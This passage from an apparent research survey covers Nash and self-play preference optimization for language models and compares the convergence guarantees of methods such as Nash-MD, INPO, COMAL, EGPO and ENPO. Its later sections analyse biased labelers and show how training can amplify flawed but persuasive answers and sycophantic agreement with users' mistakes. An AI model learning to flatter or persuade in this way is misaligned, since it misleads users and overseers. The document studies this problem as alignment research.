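It is less clear how common cycles are in real preference data. Ye, Xiong and colleagues, in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, point out that Bradley-Terry reward models reach only about 70% accuracy in practice. Cycles could explain this, but so could random disagreement. They also trained a reward model and a pairwise preference model, which takes both answers as input, from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and the same data. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, the pairwise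 model scored 94.8% and the reward model 87.8%, while their scores in the other categories differed by less than two points. Cycles are an unlikely explanation for the reasoning gap, because reasoning answers are mostly right or wrong. Answers may be easier to judge when they are compared directly.

### The von Neumann winner

Swamy and colleagues trace the idea of randomizing over the options in a cycle to voting theory of the 1960s. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) brought it to machine learning with systems such as web search in mind, where users' choices between two rankings are more reliable than absolute ratings. Most earlier work on dueling bandits had assumed a Condorcet winner, a single option that beats every other, which the Sunday example lacks.

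Dudík and colleagues define a von Neumann winner as a probability distribution w over options such that

Σ_a w(a) L(a, b) ≥ 0 for every option b,

where L(a, b) is a's lead over b. In other words, an option drawn from w beats or ties any fixed opponent on average. Such a distribution always exists. If there is a Condorcet winner, the von Neumann winner is unique and always picks it, so the new goal costs nothing when the old one makes sense.

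Duplicating a response also doesn't change the total probability the von Neumann winner gives it. If we add an exact copy of A to the Sunday example and fit a Bradley-Terry model to an equal number of comparisons for each pair, A and its copy get the highest reward instead of B, because B is now compared with two copies of its strongest opponent. The equilibrium, by contrast, only splits A's 50% between the two copies. This matters for language models, which can phrase the same answer in many ways.

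Sampling A twice as often has the same effect on the reward model as copying it. Munos and colleagues prove more generally that the best Bradley-Terry reward can depend on the policy that generated the training pairs. An ideal pairwise model avoids this dependence because it estimates each win probability separately. They therefore expect a preference model to remain usable across training rounds, whereas a reward model has to be relearned as the policy changes. But with limited data or an imperfect model, the pairwise estimates still depend on which pairs the labeler saw.

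### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues made the von Neumann winner a training target for language models. Their method first fits a pairwise preference model and then looks for the policy that solves

max over π of min over π' of P(π ≻ π').

One player picks a policy, and the opponent picks whatever policy does best against it. The game is symmetric, so its value is 1/2. The opponent can always copy the player's policy, and a policy wins exactly half the time against itself, so the player can't guarantee a win rate above 1/2. If the opponent chooses first, the player can copy the opponent's policy, so the opponent can't hold the player below 1/2. Von Neumann's minimax theorem says the value is the same in both cases, so it must be 1/2. The player's optimal policy therefore wins at least half the time against every other policy.

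"Preferred to every rival" means preferred by the given oracle P. The theorem uses no other standard of quality, and an equilibrium exists even when P is wrong. In practice, P is often a small trained model. *RSPO* (2025) gives the example of PairRM, which has 0.4 billion parameters and may misjudge responses unlike those in its training data.

A KL penalty keeps the policy near responses that the preference model can judge. With β and π0 as before, the regularized preference is

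P_β(π ≻ π') = P(π ≻ π') − β KL(π‖π0) + β KL(π'‖π0).

Each player pays for its own distance from the reference policy. Ye and colleagues read the KL weight as a measure of how far one trusts the oracle, since labelers can be unrepresentative or careless. The regularized game has exactly one equilibrium π_β, which satisfies

π_β(y) = π0(y) exp(P(y ≻ π_β)/β) / Z.

The equilibrium has the same form as the solution for a known reward, except that each response's win rate against the equilibrium policy replaces its reward. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the equilibrium can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most exp(1/β).

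The penalty weakens the guarantee that no rival policy wins more than half the time, as Liu and colleagues emphasize. In the Sunday example with a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, the regularized equilibrium gives A, B and C about 44%, 32% and 24% of the time. A rival that always answers A beats it 52.5% of the time. In general, a rival π' wins with probability at most 1/2 + β[KL(π'‖π0) − KL(π_β‖π0)]. If the rival always gives a response that the reference policy gives once in 10,000 samples, its KL divergence from the reference policy is about 9.2, so with β = 0.01 it could win up to 59% of the time.

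Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, is a variant of mirror descent. With learning rate η, each update has three steps.

1. Blend the current policy with the reference policy: π̄_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) π0(y)^(ηβ). This is a geometric mixture, which averages log-probabilities instead of probabilities.
2. Find each response's win rate against the blend, P(y ≻ π̄_t).
3. Raise the probability of responses that win often: π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π̄_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π̄_t)).

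Ordinary mirror descent for the regularized game starts from the same blend but measures win rates against the current policy. Replacing that opponent with the blend allows a simple bound on the distance to the equilibrium:

KL(π_β‖π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ηβ) KL(π_β‖π_t) + 2η².

The first term is the progress from one update, and the second is an error from taking a step of finite size. With a constant η the two balance at a distance of about 2η/β, where the guarantee stops improving. If η shrinks as 2/(β(t + 2)), the bound after T updates is

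KL(π_β‖π_T) ≤ 8 / (β²(T + 1)).

This is last-iterate convergence. The bound depends on β but not on the number of possible responses. Reducing the divergence to 0.1 takes up to 8,000 updates for β = 0.1 and up to 800,000 for β = 0.01. The proof assumes exact win rates and a separate adjustable probability for every response.

For language models, Munos and colleagues replace the exact update with a gradient method and make the weight of the reference policy in the blend a free parameter. In a summarization test judged by PaLM 2, a larger model, weights between 0.125 and 0.375 worked best. The policy trained with a weight of 0.125 won 59.2% of comparisons against a policy trained by self-play alone and 59.8% against a conventional reward-trained policy. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from the second result because the reward model and the preference model may differ in quality.

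### The average policy or the last one

Nash-MD needs samples from a blend of two models, which are awkward to generate. Self-play methods instead compare the current policy's responses with each other. The oldest justification for this applies to two separate learners that play against each other, but Swamy and colleagues prove that one is enough, because two copies of the same learner that start from the same policy stay identical. Each player's gain is the other's loss and the game looks the same from both sides, so the copies receive the same feedback and make the same updates.

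Swamy and colleagues' algorithm, SPO, samples several responses and rewards each with the fraction of the others it beats. If the underlying learner has regret Reg(T) after T rounds, the average policy is within 2Reg(T)/T of equilibrium. Standard learners have regret of order √T, so reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε² rounds. They tested SPO on simulated control tasks, including one with cyclic preferences aggregated from several subpopulations. On that task, SPO found the equilibrium, while the reward-model approach always ended with a deterministic policy.

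*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) applies the same principle to language models. Its method, SPPO, multiplies each response's probability by exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)) and renormalizes, without regularizing towards the reference policy. The theorem again bounds the average policy's duality gap in the original, unpenalized game. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) introduces ONPO, which brings the average policy's gap down to ε faster, in about 1/ε rounds, but none of these theorems covers the last policy.

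*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO)* (2024) guarantees that the last policy approaches the regularized equilibrium, with an error that falls like 1/T. INPO needs only a winner and a loser for each pair and samples both from the current policy, so it is about as easy to run as iterative DPO. The proof assumes that the policy never moves far from the reference. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, object that nobody has verified this assumption and that it would be hard to enforce.

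Liu and colleagues' COMAL algorithm reaches the equilibrium of the original game by solving a series of regularized games. It finds the equilibrium of the game anchored at the current reference policy, makes that equilibrium the new reference, and repeats. No such step increases the policy's KL divergence from the original equilibrium, whatever the KL weight. The last policy converges to the original equilibrium even if COMAL solves each game only approximately, as long as the solutions are accurate enough.

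Liu and colleagues compared the methods in a game with three responses, in which b beats a and c beats b 90% of the time, and a beats c 80% of the time. The equilibrium plays a and c with probability 4/11 each and b with probability 3/11. SPPO spiraled away from it, as did iterative DPO and iterative IPO, whose samples and reference both follow the policy. Only COMAL reached this unregularized equilibrium, while INPO settled at the regularized one, a constant distance away.

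COMAL's theorem assumes that some equilibrium gives positive probability to every response the starting policy can produce. That holds in this small game, but it would fail if we added a fourth response that always lost. Language models can produce many such responses, so the assumption seems unlikely to hold for them.

Liu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 for 18 rounds and changed COMAL's reference policy every six rounds. The oracle averaged the win probabilities of two reward models, and a single Bradley-Terry model generally can't reproduce that average. Under this oracle, COMAL beat every other trained policy at least 60% of the time. But it beat the starting model only 90.4% of the time, while iterative IPO beat it 94.2% of the time. An equilibrium policy minimizes what its best opponent can gain, which is a different goal from beating a weak opponent as often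 as possible.

### When the preferences are unknown

Most of these proofs assume P is known and concern how fast an algorithm can solve the game. Ye and colleagues ask how many labels it takes to learn P well enough. They assume the true oracle belongs to a finite class of candidate preference functions and generates each label independently. Their algorithm works like Xiong and colleagues' for hidden rewards, except that the learner fits a preference function and the main policy is that function's regularized equilibrium. The exploring policy, called the enhancer, is again one whose comparisons with the main policy are highly uncertain given past data.

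After T rounds with batches of order T log(T|𝒫|/δ)/ε², where |𝒫| is the number of candidates, at least one main policy is within ε of the regularized equilibrium with probability 1 − δ. Again, a validation set is needed to identify that policy. The required T depends on how often new comparisons can still differ from the predictions of a learner that has fitted the old ones.

Ye and colleagues also prove a bound for offline data but doubt that its coverage condition is realistic. They cite earlier measurements in which RLHF raised the average probability ratio between the trained and the initial policy above e²⁵, or about 70 billion. In their own experiment, three rounds of online training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 4.6% to 17.7%, while offline training reached 9.4%. The online version approximated the equilibrium policy with self-play and the enhancer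 policy with the best of four samples.

### Looking one step ahead

Self-play tends to circle because each update responds to a policy that is about to change. In the Sunday example, a policy that gives A too often shifts towards C, which beats A. By the time C is common, B has become the better answer, and the policy overshoots again. Extragradient methods reduce this circling by making a provisional update, then responding to the policy it produces.

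Zhou and colleagues apply this idea to the regularized game. With constants that only normalize the probabilities left out, one round of their algorithm EGPO is

log π_{t+1/2}(y) = (1 − ηβ) log π_t(y) + ηβ log π0(y) + η P(y ≻ π_t),
log π_{t+1}(y) = (1 − ηβ) log π_t(y) + ηβ log π0(y) + η P(y ≻ π_{t+1/2}).

The first line is ordinary mirror descent. The second starts again from π_t but uses the win rates against the provisional policy. If Y is the number of possible responses and η ≤ 1/(β + 2Y + 1), then

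E[KL(π_β‖π_T)] ≤ (1 − ηβ)^T KL(π_β‖π_0) + 4σ² log(3Y)/β.

Here π_0 is the policy at the start of training. The first term shrinks by a constant factor each round, which is called linear convergence because it looks like a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The second term is a noise floor, which more rounds don't lower. It comes from estimating win rates with finitely many labels, and σ² measures the spread of the estimates. The noise doesn't change the speed of convergence.

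Collecting more labels per round lowers the floor. Averaging k win-or-lose labels for each response makes σ² at most 1/(4k), so the floor is at most log(3Y)/(βk). With ten responses and β = 0.1, a floor of 0.1 takes about 340 labels per response in each half of each round. The corresponding bound for the duality gap is much looser, and reaching 0.1 under it would take about 700,000.

The theorem requires the noise to average zero and to be independent across responses. Random label flips that always pull win rates towards 50% violate the zero-average requirement, as does a labeler who consistently overrates long answers.

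Linear convergence can also be slow, because the permitted learning rate shrinks as the number of responses grows. With β = 0.1, the first term halves about every 146 rounds for ten responses and every 14,000 rounds for a thousand. If the responses are all possible paragraphs of text, convergence takes so long that the guarantee is useless in practice.

Zhou and colleagues attribute to ordinary mirror descent a rate of only 1/T, and only for the average policy. Liu and colleagues, however, prove linear last-iterate convergence for mirror descent in the same regularized game if the steps are small enough. Their bound halves every 70 updates for β = 0.1, regardless of the number of responses. It shrinks much more slowly when β is small, because its rate scales with β² while EGPO's scales with β. At β = 0.01, mirror descent needs about 6,900 updates to halve the bound, while EGPO with ten responses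 needs about 1,500 rounds. Zhou and colleagues' simulations are consistent with these rates: the two methods performed similarly for larger β, and EGPO's advantage was greatest at 0.01, the smallest value they report.

EGPO can also approach the original equilibrium. With a uniform reference policy, exact win rates and β = ε/(4 log Y), the last policy has a duality gap of at most ε after about 1/(ηε) rounds, up to logarithmic factors. The number of rounds still depends on the number of responses, through η.

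For neural networks, Zhou and colleagues implement each half of the update as one gradient step on an online version of identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that fits differences in log-probability to a target by squared error. Most other methods define each new policy as the exact minimum of a loss, which practitioners approximate with a few gradient steps, and the errors accumulate. The gradient step is equivalent to half of the update only if pairs are drawn uniformly from all responses. Most random strings of text are nonsense, so they sampled from the current model at a high temperature instead.

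In their test with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, EGPO beat the reference policy 77% of the time, compared with 73% for Nash-MD and 72% for Wang and colleagues' magnetic preference optimization (MPO). But MPO won 51% to 54% of its direct comparisons with Nash-MD. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign of non-transitive preferences, but the results contain no cycle, since MPO beats Nash-MD and both beat the reference. Averaging over responses can produce this pattern even when the preferences come from a hidden reward, as in the earlier example with the answer worth −10 points.

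### The stability limit of online IPO

The proofs so far treat every response's probability as a separate number that the algorithm can set. A neural network's parameters affect many responses at once. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, analyze self-play for this more realistic case. Their starting point is online IPO in its simplest form. It samples two responses y and y' from the current policy, gets a label p that is 1 if y wins and 0 otherwise, and takes a gradient step on

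[ log(π(y)/π0(y)) − log(π(y')/π0(y')) − (p − 1/2)/β ]².

Tiapkin and colleagues show that this is the same as a policy gradient step in which the policy plays against itself, up to scaling and clipping. With exact gradients the last policy converges linearly to the regularized equilibrium, but only if

βm ≥ G².

G limits how much the response probabilities move when the parameters change, and m measures how steep the objective is relative to the remaining shortfall. So for a given network, β must stay above G²/m.

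The condition arises because every update to the policy also changes its opponent. The policy moves towards its best response, but the best response moves too, and it moves further when β is small. Suppose the policy in the Sunday example shifts five percentage points of probability from A to C. B's win rate against it rises by 2 points, and C's falls by half a point. In the best response, the odds of B against C then rise by 28% if β = 0.1, but become twelve times as high if β = 0.01. When β is this small, the policy can keep overshooting its best response.

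It is still unclear whether online IPO itself needs the condition or only the proof does. A related algorithm does not need it when probabilities can be set directly. But in Tiapkin and colleagues' simulations with small β, the distance to equilibrium rose and fell during training, so a developer who stopped at the wrong time could end up with a worse policy than one from earlier in the run.

Their remedy is a proximal point method, similar to the one He and colleagues used to analyze iterative DPO. An outer loop adds a second penalty, (β/η) KL(π‖π_k), for moving away from the last outer policy π_k. The inner loop runs online IPO on this modified game, whose effective KL weight is β(1 + 1/η). With β = 0.01 and η = 0.1, that weight is 0.11, eleven times the original. The outer loop still leads to π_β because the original penalty remains. COMAL drops the old reference, so it leads instead to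 the equilibrium of the original game without the penalty.

The outer loop satisfies

KL(π_β‖π_k) ≤ (1 + η/2)^(−k) KL(π_β‖π_0) + 2e/β²,

where e is the error allowed in each inner solution. A small η makes the inner games stable but slows the outer loop. At η = 0.1 the first term halves about every 14 outer steps. The β² in the denominator means that a weak anchor requires very accurate inner solutions.

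With enough labels, the combined method gets within ε of the equilibrium for any β up to 1, plus a further error if the network can't represent good policies well. It needs about 1/ε² comparisons for a single prompt and 1/ε⁴ for many, the same as online IPO where its condition holds. With many prompts, halving the error therefore takes 16 times as many labels. Batches also have to grow during training, because noise shifts the best response as well as the policy.

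The practical version, Nash Prox, replaces the last outer policy with a moving average of past parameters. Tiapkin and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model with it, and a separate 27-billion-parameter model judged the results. Nash Prox beat online IPO 56.3% of the time and online DPO 53.4% of the time. Although online DPO assumes a hidden reward, it beat online IPO 52.8% of the time. The test excluded Nash-MD and EGPO because the existing implementations would have taken about 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration.

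### Rare responses in a game

Xie and colleagues showed that iterative DPO can take exponentially long to find a rare good response. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, proved in June 2026 that INPO has the same problem. For some games, if INPO makes n comparisons in each of T rounds and

4n(T + 1) ≤ δ exp(1/(4β)),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the duality gap stays above a fixed constant the whole time. For β = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, this covers the first 1.8 billion comparisons.

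To see why, suppose one response always beats all others, and the others are evenly matched. Its win rate against any policy is then 1/2 higher than theirs, so the regularized equilibrium multiplies its odds by exp(1/(2β)). Suppose also that the reference policy produces this response with probability exp(−1/(4β)), which is about one in 72 billion for β = 0.01. The equilibrium then produces it almost always, but a loop that samples from its own policy is unlikely to come across it. These preferences contain no cycle, and changing the target from a reward to an equilibrium doesn't help the loop find the response.

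Exploration is harder in a game than with a hidden reward because the learner must find strong opponents as well as good responses. The duality gap depends on the best opponent, which may use responses that neither the policy nor the equilibrium would give. Nan and colleagues' algorithm, ENPO, therefore searches for opponents.

1. Sample pairs of responses, one from an earlier policy and one from an explorer. Compare every response collected so far with fresh samples from the current policy to estimate its win rate.
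2. Fit the next policy to the mirror descent update that these win rates imply. An extra term raises the probability of the learner's own recent responses, which keeps the new policy close to the old one.
3. Choose the next explorer so that its samples reveal the largest possible disagreement between the new policy and some alternative, relative to how much past pairs already constrain that disagreement.

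XPO's extra term lowers the probability of ordinary responses. ENPO's extra term has the opposite sign and stabilizes the policy, while the explorer does the searching.

Nan and colleagues prove that regret grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors and a factor that measures how hard the game is to explore, with no factor of exp(1/β). The theorem assumes a finite class of policies that contains the equilibrium and almost every mirror descent update. The guarantee applies to the average policy, or to the best policy if the developer can identify it.

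The bound is stated in rounds, and ENPO needs about t³ comparisons in round t because it re-estimates the win rates of all earlier responses. The first 100 rounds therefore take nearly 26 million comparisons. Halving the average gap takes four times as many rounds, and so about 256 times as many labels. ENPO thus replaces an exponential data requirement with a polynomial one that is still impractical, and Nan and colleagues name smaller batches as a goal for future work. A variant called BENPO achieves regret of order log(T)/β, but it must fit an explicit preference model and solve a full game in every round.

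DENPO, the version for language models, approximates the explorer to reduce computation. In tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, trained for three rounds with different settings, INPO scored 45.8% on AlpacaEval 2 at the default setting and DENPO scored 44.3%, so exploration brought no gain. With steps eight times as large and a quarter of the KL weight, INPO fell to 26.8%, below the starting model's 28.6%, while DENPO rose to 47.9%. DENPO's best score was about two points above INPO's, and its main advantage was tolerating aggressive updates.

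INPO's good score at the default β of 0.0025 also suggests that the exponential lower bound describes unusual cases. The labeler in these experiments was a reward model that scores responses one at a time, so its preferences contained no cycles. The results are therefore evidence about exploration and stability, but not about how well the method handles preferences that no reward function can represent.

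### The guarantees side by side

In the table, "original" means the game without a KL penalty, and "regularized" means the game with one. T is the number of rounds or updates, and ε is the permitted distance from equilibrium. "Exact" means that the theorem assumes known win rates, even if the practical algorithm estimates them from labels.

| Method | Oracle access | Target | What converges, and how fast |
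|---|---|---|---|
| SPO, SPPO | Exact | Original | Average policy, 1/√T |
| ONPO | Exact | Original | Average policy, 1/T |
| Nash-MD | Exact | Regularized | Last policy, 1/T |
| INPO | Exact | Regularized | Last policy, 1/T if it stays near the reference |
| MPO | Exact | Regularized | Last policy, linear |
| Ye and colleagues | Sampled labels | Regularized | Best policy, with labels growing like 1/ε² |
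| COMAL | Exact | Original | Last policy, no rate for the full loop |
| EGPO | Exact, or with zero-mean noise | Regularized | Last policy, linear down to a noise floor |
| EGPO with small β | Exact | Original | Last policy, 1/T |
| Online IPO | Sampled labels | Regularized, β above a threshold | Last policy, 1/ε² to 1/ε⁴ labels |
| Online IPO with proximal steps | Sampled labels | Regularized, any β up to 1 | Last policy, 1/ε² to 1/ε⁴ labels |
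| ENPO | Sampled labels | Regularized | Average or best policy, regret √T |
| BENPO | Sampled labels and a game solver | Regularized | Average or best policy, regret log T |

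## What the guarantees deliver when the labeler is biased

Every theorem in the two preceding sections still holds when the labeler prefers a persuasive wrong answer to a clumsy correct one, but researchers disagree about how useful the theorems are in that case. Cai and colleagues treat a small duality gap as a certificate of approximate alignment, whereas Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a loop with an inexact oracle converges to that oracle's preferences. Kim and colleagues are right about where the loop converges. The proofs can still support a guarantee about the ideal oracle, but only if the labeler's error is bounded. How much is lost depends heavily on the KL weight and on which responses the labeler misjudges.

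### Why bias leaves the proofs intact

Suppose the ideal oracle follows a Bradley-Terry model with reward r⋆, and the labeler follows one with reward r⋆ + b, where the bias b(x, y) is how much the labeler overrates response y to prompt x. The sum r⋆ + b is also a reward, so the labels are exact samples from a Bradley-Terry model, as the theorems require. Xiong and colleagues call their reward the ground truth, but their proof uses only the fact that it generated the labels. Li and colleagues describe their target more carefully, as the optimal policy implied by the preference oracle.

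With a biased labeler, the learner must be able to express r⋆ + b, and the range of rewards may be wider, which raises the number of labels needed. If the learner can express r⋆ but not b, the theorem no longer applies, but the learner may absorb less of the bias. For example, a reward model that cannot detect a confident tone cannot directly learn that labelers like one, although it may learn to reward something else that goes with confidence.

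The game-theoretic proofs assume even less about the labeler. Munos and colleagues interpret P(y ≻ y') as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y, but their equilibrium exists for any preferences with P(y ≻ y') = 1 − P(y' ≻ y). A labeler who favors whichever answer comes first violates this condition. Shuffling the order restores it and can also cancel the bias. For example, if an answer that should win 70% of the time wins 80% when shown first and 60% when shown second, it wins 70% on average. Shuffling does not remove a preference for long, flattering or confident answers.

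### What a biased reward costs

With the reference policy fixed and correct labels, training converges to π⋆ ∝ π0 exp(r⋆/β). With biased labels it converges to

π̃ ∝ π0 exp((r⋆ + b)/β) ∝ π⋆ exp(b/β).

The bias therefore multiplies each response's probability under the ideal policy by exp(b/β), before normalization. To find the cost, insert the DPO expression for the reward, r⋆ = β log(π⋆/π0) + β log Z, into the true objective. For any policy π, the result for a given prompt is

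J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π⋆).

The best possible score is β log Z, so the loss from training on the biased labels is exactly

J(π⋆) − J(π̃) = β KL(π̃‖π⋆).

If b is the same for all responses to a prompt, π̃ equals π⋆ and the loss is zero. For example, a labeler can overrate every response to a medical question by the same amount without causing any loss. The loss comes from differences in bias between responses to the same prompt.

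If those differences are small compared with β, the approximation used earlier for estimation errors applies to the bias too. With the variance taken over responses from π⋆, the loss is about

Var(b)/(2β).

Suppose the reference policy gives two equally good answers equally often, and the labeler overrates one of them by 0.1. The loss is 0.00125 at β = 1 and 0.011 at β = 0.1. Reducing β tenfold, which weakens the pull toward the reference policy, therefore increases the loss from the same labeling error about ninefold.

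The loss also has an upper limit. Xiong and colleagues' identity for the shortfall of a policy trained on an estimated reward, applied to the labeler's reward, gives

J(π⋆) − J(π̃) = E_π̃[b] − E_π⋆[b] − β KL(π⋆‖π̃).

The first term is the average overrating of the trained policy's answers, and the second is the same average for the ideal policy's answers. Their difference is at most max b − min b, and the KL term can only reduce it, so the loss is at most max b − min b at any β. The loss is also at most (max b − min b)²/(8β), because the variance of b is at most a quarter of its squared range under every policy between π⋆ and π̃. This second bound is tighter when β is large.

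A bias can harm the policy even if the labeler always ranks answers correctly. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that doubling all rewards has the same effect on the policy as halving β. A labeler who picks the right winners too consistently therefore moves the policy further from the reference than the ideal oracle would.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate how a shift in labels changes rewards. Suppose one label in five comes from raters whose working conditions make them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the more soothing of two answers. If the ideal preference is 50%, the pooled labels favor the soothing answer 53% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.12 in a Bradley-Terry model. Training then multiplies the soothing answer's odds by exp(0.12/β), which is 3.3 for β = 0.1 and about 165,000 for β = 0.01.

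A shift of three percentage points is also hard to detect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters who each give one label and work in groups of 200. If judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the labels are only as informative as 48 independent ones. The standard error is then about seven points, compared with 1.6 for 1,000 independent labels. The correlation doesn't change the average shift, but it makes the shift harder to detect. They chose these values for illustration, and nobody has measured the correlation among preference raters.

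### A rare but persuasive flaw

Large biases on rare responses have a different effect. Suppose an assistant can give sound answers, with a true reward of 1, or flawed but persuasive ones, with a true reward of 0. The reference policy gives sound answers 99% of the time. The labeler rates sound answers correctly but gives flawed ones 1.5 instead of 0.

When the labeler compares a flawed answer with a sound one, it chooses the flawed answer with probability σ(0.5), or 62%. The ideal oracle would choose it 27% of the time. The labeler's policy gives flawed answers with odds of exp(0.5/β)/99.

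| KL weight, fixed reference | Flawed answers | Average reward according to the labeler | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 1.005 | 0.990 |
| β = 1 | 1.6% | 1.008 | 0.984 |
| β = 0.2 | 11% | 1.055 | 0.890 |
| β = 0.1 | 60% | 1.300 | 0.400 |
| β = 0.05 | 99.6% | 1.498 | 0.004 |

As the anchor weakens, the reward the developer can measure rises while the true reward falls. Training with β = 0.1 would have reduced flawed answers to about one in two million if the labels had been correct, but with the biased labels it was worse than not training.

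At β = 0.1, the loss in the true objective is 0.81, within the limit of 1.5. The approximation Var(b)/(2β) gives a loss of only 0.000005. It fails because it weights each response by its probability under π⋆, which almost never produces a flawed answer, and because a bias of 1.5 is large compared with β. After the loop converges, each further round adds 0.81 to regret under the ideal oracle, even though regret under the labeler stops growing.

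Real reward models show biases of this kind. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with public reward models. The responses that agreed received the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They also tested best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Increasing N produced more agreement with the user's mistake on prompts where the reward favored agreement, and less on the others.

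Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote a prompt also labels the responses. Someone who shares the misconception in the prompt has no reason to prefer an answer that corrects it.

Training makes flawed answers more common when the average of exp(r/β) is higher among flawed answers than among sound ones, where r is the learned reward. When β is small, a few flawed answers with very high rewards can raise that average enough to make flawed answers more common, even if their average reward is lower than that of sound answers.

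For example, suppose 10% of the reference policy's answers are flawed, and the labeler correctly gives 99% of those a reward of 0. The other 1% are persuasive and get 1.5, while sound answers get 1. This labeler looks excellent because it picks flawed answers over sound ones 27.2% of the time, close to the ideal oracle's 26.9%. Training at β = 0.2 reduces the share of flawed answers from 10% to 1.4%. But training at β = 0.1 raises it to 14%, and at β = 0.05 to 96%, with nearly all the flawed answers being persuasive ones. A developer who tested only β = 0.2 would conclude that the labels were good.

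### What happens when the reference policy moves

Versions of iterative DPO that replace the reference policy after each round aim for the highest reward, without a lasting KL penalty.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that plain policy gradient training with a fixed reference can make the best response exponentially rare before its probability recovers. This can happen even when the gradients are exact and the starting model gives that response often. Resetting the reference avoids the problem, because each round can then keep the model close to its current reference and still contribute to long-run progress.

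When the labeler is biased, the bias b accumulates over rounds along with the true reward r⋆. After t exact rounds, the policy is proportional to π0 exp(t(r⋆ + b)/β). In the example where 1% of answers start out flawed, each round at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of a flawed answer by exp(5), so flawed answers make up 60% of answers after the first round and 99.6% after the second. A stronger anchor only delays this. At β = 1, the share rises from 1% to 1.6% after one round, 11% after five, 60% after ten and 99.6% after twenty.

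*TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes the same mechanism for noisy preferences: a policy affected by bad labels becomes the next reference and carries the error into the next objective. Flawed answers can even become rarer at first, which makes early results misleading. In the example where only 1% of flawed answers are persuasive, the first round at β = 0.2 reduces the share of flawed answers from 10% to 1.4%, but the second raises it to 14%, the third to 67% and the fourth to 96%.

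A moving reference can also remove the effect of a bias. If the labeler overrates flawed answers by 0.9 instead of 1.5, sound answers still get the higher reward, and the loop eventually eliminates the flawed ones. With a fixed reference and β = 0.1, their share would stay at 0.37%. In the long run, a moving reference leads the policy to whichever answer the labeler ranks first, so a bias matters only if it keeps the best answer from ranking first.

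Huang and colleagues' guarantees hold in full when the labeler is biased. With exact updates, the shortfall in the labeler's reward after t rounds is at most β log(C)/t, where C is the average number of samples needed to get a best response from the starting model. In the example, the labeler's best responses are the flawed ones, so C is 100 and the bound at β = 0.1 is 0.46/t. The actual shortfall is 0.20 after one round and 0.002 after two.

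If each update is accurate enough, the guarantees also ensure that on most prompts, every policy in the run gives the best responses at least half as often as the starting model did. With this labeler, that protects the flawed answers, while nothing protects the sound ones, which matters if the developer later finds a better labeler. After two biased rounds at β = 0.1, one exact round with correct labels would bring flawed answers back down to 1%. After four biased rounds, the policy gives a sound answer only about once in five million samples. New pairs would then almost never contain one for the better labeler to choose, so the developer would have to return to an earlier model.

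The same procedure helps when the labels are accurate. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) used a program to label solutions by checking their final answers. On MATH, a set of competition problems, training with a fixed reference raised a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model's accuracy from 46.1% to 48.0%, while training with a moving reference raised it to 51.2%. But even this labeler was biased, because it accepted solutions in which the model sometimes gave a memorized answer after faulty reasoning. The developers therefore removed winning solutions in which the model had ignored a programming error just before giving the right answer.

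### When the target is an equilibrium

In a game, the labeler's error is a difference between probabilities. Let P⋆ be the ideal oracle's preferences and P̃ the labeler's, and suppose that for every pair of responses,

|P̃(y ≻ y') − P⋆(y ≻ y')| ≤ ε.

Let π̃ now be the equilibrium under P̃. By definition, P̃(π̃ ≻ π') ≥ 1/2 for every rival π'. A win rate between two policies is an average over pairs of responses, so changing the oracle changes it by at most ε. Therefore

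P⋆(π̃ ≻ π') ≥ 1/2 − ε for every rival π'.

If the labeler is never off by more than five percentage points, the equilibrium policy wins at least 45% of comparisons against any rival, as judged by the ideal oracle. If the policy has not fully converged, the guaranteed win rate falls by half its duality gap under the labeler's preferences P̃. More rounds reduce this gap but not the labeler's error ε. If the game includes a KL penalty, the guarantee also falls by whatever advantage a rival could gain by moving further from the reference policy.

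The bound is nearly as tight as possible. Suppose the ideal oracle prefers A to B 55% of the time and the labeler does so 49% of the time, so ε is 0.06. The labeler's equilibrium always gives B, which wins 45% of comparisons with A under the ideal oracle, while the bound guarantees 44%. The six-point error makes the policy always give B when the best policy always gives A, but little is lost because both preference rates are close to 50%.

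The guarantee requires the labeler's error to be small on every pair, which is a very demanding condition. In the example with 1% flawed answers, the labeler is wrong only about pairs that contain one answer of each kind, which make up about 2% of pairs drawn from the reference policy. The error on those pairs is 35 percentage points, or 0.7 points averaged over all pairs. The equilibrium without a KL penalty consists entirely of flawed answers, which the ideal oracle prefers to sound ones only 27% of the time. This is consistent with the correct bound, which uses ε = 0.35 and guarantees a win rate of only 15%. Using the average error instead would wrongly imply that the equilibrium wins at least 49.3% of comparisons.

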